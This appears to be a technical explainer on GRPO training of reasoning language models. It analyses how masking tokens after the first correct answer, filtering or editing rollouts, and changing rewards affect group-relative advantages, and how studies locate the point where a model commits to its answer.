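# Masking trailing tokens and filtering rollouts in GRPO training: what happens to group-relative advantages

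## How GRPO turns a group of rewards into token updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the program scores each one, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which has since become a standard way to train reasoning models.

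Models trained with GRPO often keep writing after they reach the right answer, checking it again, restating it, or trying a second route. Some training recipes leave those later tokens out of the loss or drop whole answers that ramble. Either change can have wider effects than intended, because how much an answer counts in GRPO depends on the other answers in its group rather than on a fixed standard.

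### Policies, verifiers and baselines

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing the next token is called the policy. Sampling from the policy token by token until it stops produces a rollout, which is one complete response with its reasoning and final answer. A verifier then assigns the rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It may compare final answers for mathematics or run tests for code. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the verifier alone determines what counts as correct. GRPO only converts the resulting list of rewards into an update.

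That conversion is less obvious than it sounds, since nobody can differentiate through a verifier's verdict or add up the rewards of every response a model might write. The policy gradient is the standard way round. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that training should raise, the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over sampled responses $y$ to a prompt $x$:

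$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is a score vector, the direction in which to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely in its context. "Score" is a statistical term here and is unrelated to the verifier's scores. In practice, we sample some responses, multiply each response's score vectors by its reward, average the results, and move the weights in the direction of that average.

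This estimate is very noisy when it uses raw rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers contribute nothing, and every right answer gets the same weight whether the problem was trivial or nearly impossible. Subtracting a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward before multiplying can reduce this noise. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than expected. Next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so a change that raises some must lower others, and the score vector averages to exactly zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore does not change the expected gradient, so the baseline adds no bias.

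Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO modifies, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts rewards. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model under training. GRPO drops the critic and instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, using their mean reward as the baseline. Since all the rollouts answer the same question, comparing their rewards with the mean cancels out the question's difficulty. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training runs, Verma (2026) considers this an improvement over a critic, which has to estimate difficulty and can get it wrong.

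The zero-average argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored, but the group mean includes that rollout's own reward. Bay and Yearick show that this is harmless because the reward minus the group mean equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between the reward and the mean reward of the other rollouts, where $G$ is the group size. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger learning rate would offset.

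### One training step

Suppose the model generates eight rollouts for one prompt, so $G = 8$. In three, it reaches the correct answer at token 400 and keeps writing until token 2,000. In one, it reaches the correct answer at token 400 and stops. The other four are 2,000 tokens long and wrong.

| Rollouts | Reward | Length in tokens | Correct answer reached at | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2,000 | token 400 | +1 |
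| 4 | 1 | 400 | token 400 | +1 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 2,000 | never | −1 |

The commitment point of a rollout is the first point at which a program can extract the correct final answer. Locating it in real text takes care. The tokens after it form the tail. In this example, each correct rollout reaches its commitment point at token 400. Rollouts 1 to 3 have tails of 1,600 tokens each, so tails make up 4,800 of the group's 14,400 tokens, or one third.

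Each step begins by sampling $G$ rollouts for every prompt in the batch from a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common now. The software records each token's probability at the time of sampling because the loss will need it. In Verma's runs, generation took the large majority of each step's time, so a rollout that a later rule discards has already taken nearly as much time as one that is kept.

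*Score.* The verifier returns the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, which are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the example group. In 2024 the DeepSeek researchers used a trained reward model instead of a rule-based checker, but the arithmetic that follows is the same.

*Normalise.* Each reward becomes a group-relative advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

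When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Substituting these gives the two values that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, use in their analysis:

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The advantages of the $k$ correct rollouts add up to $+\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ and those of the wrong ones to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, so the group sums to zero. In the example $k = 4$, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and every advantage is +1 or −1. Uneven splits give advantages of different sizes. With one correct rollout out of eight, that rollout gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With seven correct, each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. A correct rollout's advantage is largest when it is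 the only correct one in the group, and it then equals $\sqrt{G-1}$, which *sGPO* (2026) also derives. When all eight rewards are the same, $\sigma$ is zero and the group gives no signal; implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the advantages are zero instead of undefined.

The normalised advantages here depend only on which answers are right or wrong, not on the scale of the rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and the normalised advantages are identical. The scale does matter for methods that skip the division by $\sigma$, such as Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Dr. GRPO's advantages in the example would be +0.5 and −0.5. Compared with Dr. GRPO, dividing by $\sigma$ also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or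 almost never solves.

GRPO now attaches $\hat A_i$ to every token of rollout $i$. In rollout 1, token 390, where the solution is about to appear, and token 1,900, deep in the tail, both get +1. This uniform credit motivates most attempts to treat tails differently. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient as one sum over the sentences up to the answer and another over the sentences after it, both multiplied by the same number. Wei, Shi and colleagues note that a shared positive advantage does not mean that training reinforces every token after the answer. The concern arises when continuing past the answer is correlated with being correct, as it was in their early rollouts.

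*Average.* The loss compares each token's probability under the weights now in training with its recorded probability at sampling time. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for that ratio. The contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

GRPO inherits clipping from PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token with positive advantage once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, and to lower the probability of a token with negative advantage once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once its probability passes 0.012.

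The trainer then has to combine thousands of token terms into one number, and the loss denominator is what it divides them by. There are three common choices. With $T_i$ for the length of rollout $i$, dividing by a rollout's own length gives

$$\mathcal J_{\text{own}} = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

which is the original GRPO rule. Dividing by the token count gives

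$$\mathcal J_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

which is the rule in *DAPO*, shown here for a single group; over a batch of several prompts, the sums run over all their rollouts. Dividing by a constant gives

$$\mathcal J_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{G\,T_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is a fixed number such as the maximum length that the trainer allows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed this form, and *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses it for an image-perception model. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), writes Dr. GRPO with no length term at all, which is the same thing up to a constant factor. In the example the own-length denominators are 2,000 for seven rollouts and 400 for rollout 4, while the token count is 14,400. Huang and colleagues call the own-length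 rule sequence aggregation and the token-count rule token aggregation, and both names are common in the literature.

The original objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from a reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many later recipes, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, leave out this penalty.

*Update.* Backpropagation computes the gradient of the objective, and the optimiser uses it to change the weights. On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect, so each token contributes its score vector times its advantage, divided by the denominator. The DeepSeek researchers made one update per batch of rollouts before sampling again. DAPO makes 16, and the ratios start to differ from 1 at the second. The trainer then copies the new weights to the engine that generates rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Verma treats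 this copying as part of the algorithm, since an engine with old weights would generate rollouts from a different policy from the one being trained, and the mismatch would not show up in the loss.

### What the update amounts to

For right-or-wrong rewards the whole step collapses into a short formula. Let $s_i$ be the score vector of rollout $i$, the sum over its tokens, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the means over the correct and the wrong rollouts. Bay and Yearick prove that

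$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\, s_i = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and call it the group-standard-deviation identity. It means that GRPO moves the weights away from the average wrong rollout and towards the average correct one. The strength of that move grows with the disagreement in the group: for eight rollouts the multiplier is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all agree.

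The result follows from adding the contributions of the correct and wrong rollouts and dividing by $G$. The correct rollouts contribute $k\sqrt{(G-k)/k}\,\bar s_+ = \sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar s_+$, and the wrong ones contribute $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar s_-$. Because this is algebra, it holds for any group of any size, but it covers only binary rewards and the first update, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick also describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update, which seems slightly too strong for a real network because the length of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ also varies from prompt to prompt. The description is exact in the one-parameter model on which they tested their predictions, because that length equals 1 there.

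The identity uses plain sums over tokens, which matches a constant denominator. Huang and colleagues derive the same factor $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when each rollout's sum is divided by its own length, but each rollout then contributes the average of its token terms instead of their sum.

In the example, the update is half the difference between the two means. Rollout 1's term in $\bar s_+$ is the sum of 2,000 token vectors, 400 that lead up to the answer and 1,600 that come after it. We can reduce the influence of those 1,600 vectors at several points in the step, and what else changes depends on which point we choose.

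### Four places to intervene

A token mask acts at the averaging stage. It is a weight $m_{i,t}$ of 0 or 1 on each token term, and it leaves the rollout's reward alone. Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, a paper on training software agents, use one to exclude text that came from tools and not from the model:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{mask}} = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} m_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}$$

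The mask does not appear in the formula for $\hat A_i$. Masking the tails of rollouts 1 to 3 still leaves four correct and four wrong rollouts in the group, so $\sigma$ is still 0.5 and every advantage is still +1 or −1. However, fewer tokens contribute to $\bar s_+$. This version divides by the number of tokens that remain, which is a separate choice from masking. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) masks the final-answer tokens, keeps the reasoning tokens, and does not divide by length.

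Masking a token removes its contribution to the current update without applying a gradient in the opposite direction. *GRIT* (2026), which masks tokens in correct responses when they have too little to do with the image, makes this distinction between masking and discouraging a token explicit. A masked tail token in rollout 1 therefore goes from +1 to 0, not −1. Its probability may still change because the unmasked tokens still update the weights that all tokens share. A KL penalty can also keep acting on it unless the mask covers that term too, as it does in both *ClawGym II* and *Don't Peek at the Answer*.

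A rollout filter removes a whole response, either before or after the rewards are normalised into advantages. Group Filtered Policy Optimization, the method of *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), filters before normalisation. It samples a larger group, keeps a subset with some desirable property such as brevity, and computes the mean and standard deviation over that subset. The rest get an advantage of zero. Removing a rollout at this stage changes $k$ and $G$, which changes the advantages of the remaining rollouts as a side effect. Filtering after normalisation leaves those advantages unchanged and only removes the filtered rollout's tokens from the loss.

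Editing changes a rollout's text between sampling and scoring. Wei and colleagues take a rollout that continues after the answer, keep the part up to a verified stopping point, cut the remaining reasoning, and have the model write a new ending. The edited copy joins the original in the group before normalisation, so its own reward shifts the mean for the whole group. The new ending is also not an ordinary sample, because the policy did not produce it during a normal rollout.

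A change to the reward takes effect when responses are scored. *DAPO* adds a length penalty that falls linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and it affects every token of the long response equally, including the reasoning that found the answer. With this penalty, rewards are not binary, so the two-value formula for the advantages no longer applies.

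| Intervention | Where it enters | Rewards | Advantages of the other rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask | averaging | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rollout filter, early | before normalising | removed rollout's reward drops out | recomputed |
| Rollout filter, late | averaging | all still count in the mean | unchanged |
| Rollout edit | between sampling and scoring | edited text gets its own | recomputed |
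| Reward change | scoring | altered | recomputed |

The names that papers and code libraries give these operations don't reliably indicate which one is being used. DAPO's "Overlong Filtering", for instance, masks the loss of responses that hit the length limit. Taken literally, that is a late filter, because the truncated responses stop contributing tokens to the loss but their rewards still count in the group mean and so affect the advantage of every response that finished.

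## Finding where the answer is reached

In the example group, every correct rollout reaches its answer at token 400. Real rollouts aren't labeled this way, so a recipe that masks tails needs a way to find the commitment point. Some methods use the text the model wrote, while others interrupt the model and make it answer. Different methods can put the boundary in quite different places in the same rollout.

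### Reading the answer from the text

The method that needs the least compute is a text search for the answer in its required format. Wu (2025) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers inside a `\boxed{}` command, and measured rambling by counting the tokens after the box. This misses any rambling before the box. A reasoning model can work out a result and check it twice before boxing it, and both checks would then stay in the loss.

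Wei and colleagues look for an earlier point. They split the reasoning into sentences and test successively longer prefixes, starting with the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. For each prefix, a parser extracts a candidate answer and a verifier checks it. The first prefix that passes marks the boundary. If none passes, they put the boundary at the last sentence, which leaves an empty tail.

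The parser has to distinguish an answer from a number that happens to match it. If the correct answer is 12 and the model writes that 12 cases remain to be checked, a crude parser will count that 12 as the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model for this, instructing it to identify the quantity the problem asks for and mark every line that states a value for it. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it marked in 100 rollouts.

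### Forcing an answer

A model can sometimes give the correct answer before it has written it anywhere, and a text search can't detect this. Forced answering tests for it by cutting the rollout after each reasoning step, from the first to the last. At each cut, it appends an instruction to answer immediately, lets the model write a short answer, and checks that answer.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use this procedure to label training data for ProFIL, a method that filters out whole rollouts. At each step boundary the model gets up to 64 tokens for its answer and always picks the most probable next token. The check depends on the task. For mathematics it compares numbers, and for programming it runs the forced code and accepts it if more than half the tests pass. Write $F(x, y_{1:j})$ for the forced answer to problem $x$ after the first $j$ steps, and $a^\star$ for the correct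 answer. The commitment point is then

$$c = \min\{\,j : F(x, y_{1:j}) = a^\star\,\}$$

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute. A 2,000-token rollout with 20-token sentences has 100 places to stop, and generating 64 tokens at each would add 6,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the rollout. Parekh and Goyal therefore do the forcing once, before reinforcement learning starts, and train a small classifier on the resulting labels.

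Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer instead of the correct one. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, close it with the model's end-of-reasoning marker, and append "Therefore, the final answer is". They then record the answer and the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. They call the sentence with the largest rise, $p_i - p_{i-1}$, the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounts for most of the change. Since the boundary marks where the model settled on its final answer, a wrong rollout can have one too.

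### Why the first correct prefix may be a bad place to stop

A correct forced answer shows that the model could answer correctly at that prefix, but not that longer prefixes will preserve the answer. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes this limitation of its own test.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found an extreme case in sums with four- and six-digit numbers. Versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model could often give the right total before any reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply once the written working began and recovered only near the end. Dalton cautions that the model may still have had the answer while accuracy was low, since a prefix that stops halfway through a column sum can bias the forced answer towards an intermediate result. Either way, the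 first-correct rule would often put the boundary before the first token of reasoning, and the mask would cover the whole solution.

Dalton's stricter rule requires the forced answer to stay correct at every later boundary:

$$c_{\text{stable}} = \min\{\,j : F(x, y_{1:i}) = a^\star \ \text{for every } i \ge j\,\}$$

Under this rule, in every combination tested, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a stable correct answer by the halfway mark, and at most 44.4% had by the 80% mark. Models can do much of this addition without writing anything down, so the gap between the two rules may be smaller on problems that need written reasoning.

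Brief changes of answer are common on other tasks too. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence and counted the changes. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, Qwen3-4B changed its answer 7.15 times per trace on average, and many of these changes reversed within a few sentences. The average fell to 1.64 when they counted a change only if the new answer held for a set number of consecutive steps.

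Wei and colleagues add a different safeguard. The correct answer can first appear inside an unfinished calculation or as a provisional remark, so they start looking for a safe stopping point at the first correct prefix. They append the words "Final Answer" and have the model continue. If the model outputs the same verified answer and closes its reasoning, they accept the prefix. If not, they extend the prefix by one sentence and repeat the test. When they removed the test, accuracy on selected competition problems declined and the text after the reasoning grew longer. They suggest that some prefixes ended too early, so the model had to finish solving the problem in the part meant for presenting the answer.

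Dynamic Rollout Editing cuts the text at the boundary, so a misplaced boundary can break the rollout. Masking leaves the text intact, but a misplaced boundary still removes credit from the sentences that complete the calculation.

### Whether the tail affects the answer

The case for masking is strongest if the tail contributes nothing to the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shifted a fixed share of the numbers in the reasoning up or down by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they kept the full reasoning and corrupted only numbers after the commitment boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers within it.

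| Numbers corrupted | Answer kept, corruption before the boundary | Answer kept, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The table probably overstates how much more the earlier numbers matter. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted those numbers, they also removed the tail, so the model had no later text that might correct the errors. When they corrupted the tail, the model could still read the intact solution. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to come from the design alone.

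At 20% corruption, the tail changed the answer in the remaining 5% of runs, and at 50% it did so in 28%. The model evidently uses the tail when it answers. Masking does not prevent this, because it removes the tail from the loss but not from the rollout. Masked tokens may therefore affect the reward, and in a few rollouts masking will withhold credit or blame from tokens that did. Without any corruption, though, the text up to the boundary reproduced the final answer in every retained trace, so the 5% does not mean that the answer needed the tail.

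Scalena and colleagues did not repeat the corruption test on their other two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B, but they located the boundary in all three, and confidence stayed high after it. The Gemma model often reached its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%, depending on the dataset. These figures exclude traces where the model already answered correctly without reasoning.

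Ordinary, uncorrupted tails mostly repeat the answer. Kang and colleagues examined the stretches between successive candidate answers for eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of these stretches left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Still, stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate lowered average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, and by 5.8 on AIME 2025. This is a weaker objection to masking than it looks, because a change from wrong to right happens before the first correct answer, so a mask that starts there does not cover it.

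A model can also lose a correct answer in the tail. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking, and uses verbose overthinking for the kind that only wastes tokens. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled eight chains of reasoning for each of 367 problems and found that 100 of the 2,936 chains, or 3.4%, were correct at some early point and wrong at the end. Forcing an answer more often raises this count, since it catches more answers that are only briefly correct. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduced the noise by sampling 16 answers at each position instead of one. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, but when it did change, losses became more common relative to gains.

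Across five models, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final one. This is probably an overestimate, because it includes early matches that did not last. Studies partly disagree about what determines the length of this tail. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b settled on an answer much earlier on easy recall questions than on hard science questions, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task. Either way, masking a fixed final share of every rollout would be a poor substitute for finding where the answer is reached.

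### False boundaries and their cost

Forced answers can be right by luck. On a four-option question, a blind guess is correct a quarter of the time. If the model makes five independent guesses before it has worked anything out, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

so the first-correct rule would mark a false early boundary in about 76% of cases. This is an upper-end figure, because successive guesses are correlated. Datta and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, between 50% and 68% of traces, depending on the model, never moved from the answer given before any reasoning. A model that made one blind guess and repeated it five times would produce a false boundary only 25% of the time. Luck matters much less for numeric answers. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

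Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the 76% to about 4% if the guesses were independent, but a guess repeated at every position would still be right 25% of the time. Sampling several answers at each position detects random guessing, because at least 12 of 16 independent blind guesses would be correct only about 4 times in 100,000. It does not detect a model that consistently guesses the same letter, because if that letter happens to be correct, every sample is correct. A recipe could instead leave a rollout unmasked whenever the model already answers correctly without reasoning. This would protect the reasoning in those rollouts but also keep their tails.

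The instruction to answer can also distort the measurement. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compared the answers that the same truncated chains gave with and without this instruction, and the two agreed on correctness in 85.7% of cases. The paper concludes that the instruction matters little, which seems fair for average accuracy, but one disagreement in seven is a lot for a trainer that sets a boundary in each rollout.

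Placing the boundary too early is worse than placing it too late, because an early boundary removes credit for solving the problem, while a late one only loses some of the benefit of masking. Suppose a lucky guess puts the boundary in rollout 1 at token 100 instead of token 400. The mask then covers 300 tokens of real reasoning, including the step that found the answer, and their advantage of +1 no longer contributes to the update. If the boundary is at token 700 instead, 300 tail tokens keep their +1, as they would in ordinary GRPO. This favours Dalton's stable rule and the closing test from Wei and colleagues, since both either keep the boundary at the first correct prefix or move it later.

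### Why the mask falls mostly on correct rollouts

The choice of rule also determines which rollouts have a boundary at all.

| Boundary | Does a wrong rollout have one? |
|---|---|
| First boxed answer (Wu) | Yes, if it boxed anything |
| First correct answer in the text (Wei and colleagues) | Only if it stated the correct answer and then abandoned it |
| First correct forced answer (Parekh and Goyal) | Only if some prefix gave the correct answer |
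| Stable correct answer (Dalton) | No, if the last forced answer is wrong too |
| Largest rise in confidence (Scalena and colleagues) | Yes, where the model settled on its wrong answer |

Wrong rollouts often have long tails too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about images and found that in 33.8% of errors, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. A masking rule based on the model's own answer would also mask these tails, but one based on the correct answer leaves them in the loss, where every token still has a negative advantage.

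The first-correct rule can also set a boundary in a rollout whose final answer is wrong. This happens when the model reaches the correct answer and then changes it, or when a forced answer to a multiple-choice question is correct by chance. In the first case, the rollout has a negative advantage, and the mask removes that negative signal from the tail, where the model went wrong, but leaves it on the reasoning that found the answer. A trainer can avoid both problems by masking only rollouts with a correct final answer, but then the mask affects only tokens with positive advantages.

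In the example group, the four wrong rollouts never reach the correct answer, so the mask removes none of their 8,000 tokens, which have an advantage of −1. It removes 4,800 of the 6,400 tokens with an advantage of +1.

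## Which reasoning steps receive credit when the tail is masked

Rollout 1's tail receives the same +1 advantage as its solution, which seems to reward rambling. Wei and colleagues looked for signs of this in a real training run, in which they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. As accuracy on AIME 2024 rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer.

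They also compared correct and wrong rollouts for the same prompt. Wrong rollouts often have no commitment point, so they counted how often each rollout repeated its final answer. Correct rollouts repeated theirs more often. One prompt asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. Early in training, the model worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but converted it wrongly and answered 344. Midway through, it correctly answered 204. Late in training, it boxed 204, verified it, and boxed it again.

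Wei and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which correct rollouts ramble slightly more at the start of training, the shared advantage reinforces the rambling along with the solution, and the difference grows. Their measurements fit this account but don't establish it. The loop requires that, among rollouts that have already reached the answer, those that continue get a higher advantage on average than those that stop. Comparing correct rollouts with wrong ones doesn't test this. Rollout 4, for example, stopped at the answer and also got +1.

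### What the tail contributes on average

Suppose that at token 400 the model stops with probability 1/4 and continues with probability 3/4, and that all four correct rollouts face this choice. With an advantage of +1, a rollout that stops pushes the stop token's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) up by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a rollout that continues pushes it down by 0.25. Rollout 4 stops and contributes +0.75, while rollouts 1 to 3 continue and contribute −0.25 each, so the total is zero. More rollouts continue, but each has a smaller effect because the model already gave continuing a higher probability.

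The same cancellation applies to the whole tail. Split a rollout into a prefix $u$, which ends at the commitment point, and a tail $v$, with score vectors $s_u$ and $s_v$. If the prefix already settles the reward, the advantage $A$ does not depend on $v$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s_v \mid u] = A\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid u) = A\,\nabla_\theta\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid u) = A\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

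Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient, and the same reasoning applies here to part of a rollout. The other rollouts in the group don't affect the argument, because the model samples them independently. Masking the tail therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

Masking does reduce noise. Since $s_v$ averages to zero after every prefix, it is uncorrelated with the prefix's contribution, and the two variances add. With $g = \mathbb{E}[A\,s_u]$,

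$$\mathbb{E}\|A(s_u+s_v)-g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|A\,s_u-g\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[A^2\|s_v\|^2\big]$$

The last term is the noise that the mask removes, and it grows with every token in the tail. *ViRA* (2026) says that several baselines can be unbiased, so they must be compared by variance and by which rollouts they credit. By that standard, masking is better if the derivation holds. *ViRA* also notes that GRPO's division by a group statistic introduces its own bias. Masking neither adds to that bias nor removes it.

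If the derivation held exactly, GRPO would not encourage tails at all, and masking them would not make the model write shorter ones. So any systematic effect of the mask has to come from a failed assumption. There are four:

- The text up to the commitment point settles the reward.
- The loss denominator is a constant. Dividing by a length makes the weight of each token depend on the tail, which is the subject of the next section.
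- Clipping is inactive. Sampling from slightly older weights does not break the cancellation, because the probability ratios correct for it token by token. Clipping does break it, because it drops some of the terms that would have cancelled.
- The trainer can recognise the commitment point from the text up to that point. The first-correct rule meets this condition. Dalton's stable rule does not, since it also uses later text, and neither does the rule based on the largest rise in confidence.

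### When the tail changes the reward

A model can find the right answer and then talk itself out of it. Let $q(u)$ be the probability that a rollout with prefix $u$ ends with the correct answer, and let $a_+$ and $a_-$ be the advantages it would receive if it ended right or wrong. Tails that end right contribute $a_+\nabla q$ on average and tails that end wrong contribute $-a_-\nabla q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s_v\mid u] = (a_+ - a_-)\,\nabla_\theta\, q(u)$$

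Masking the whole tail removes this training signal, which favours tails that keep a correct answer. For rollout 1, $a_+$ is +1. Had it ended wrong, only three of the eight rollouts would have been correct and its advantage would have been −0.77, so the mask removes $1.77\,\nabla q$. If the tail never changes the outcome, $q$ is always 1 and its gradient is zero, so the mask removes no signal.

Masking the tail only in rollouts with a correct final answer removes the $a_+$ part and keeps the other part. For rollout 1, that leaves $0.77\,\nabla q$, about 44% of the signal. The trainer still discourages tails that spoil an answer, which is a good reason to prefer this narrower mask.

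The missing signal is probably small on most mathematics problems. Across the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The mask doesn't cover corrections of a wrong first answer, so it mainly removes the incentive not to change a correct answer to a wrong one. As noted earlier, 3.4% of chains made that change, which suggests that the lost incentive matters on a minority of prompts.

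Lee, Dai and colleagues call this answer drift in *Know When to Stop* (2026), and their method, DASH, trains against it directly. DASH divides each rollout at every point where the model states an answer. A segment that leads to a correct answer gets positive credit, which shrinks each time the model confirms that answer again. A segment that leads to a wrong answer gets negative credit, which grows stronger towards the end of the segment. In a drifted rollout, the reasoning before the first stated answer gets weak positive credit, whereas GRPO would give it the same negative advantage as the rest of the rollout.

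On a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, DASH raised average accuracy across four competition-level benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% when added to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when added to Dr. GRPO. The gains are modest and uneven. On AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues found the most drift, adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. DASH also gives drifted rollouts a partial reward, and removing that reward lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than removing any other component. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the changed rewards rather than from dividing the credit.

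### The decision to stop

In most reinforcement learning, the environment ends an episode, for example when a game is won or lost. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end-of-text token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that this makes the episode's length an output of the policy. A reasoning model usually makes two stopping decisions, one to end its reasoning and one to end its response. Both come after the commitment point, and a mask over the whole tail covers them.

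Without a length limit, masking the decision to stop would make no difference on average, because unmasked GRPO doesn't push the model toward or away from stopping on average either, as the example at token 400 showed. But real runs have a length limit, and a rollout that reaches it before writing a final answer normally gets a reward of 0. Stopping in time then affects $q$, and the mask removes the incentive to do it. The first-correct rule makes this worse, because if a rollout solves the problem at token 400 and then checks its work until it hits the limit, the mask removes the checking from the loss but leaves the negative advantage on the solution.

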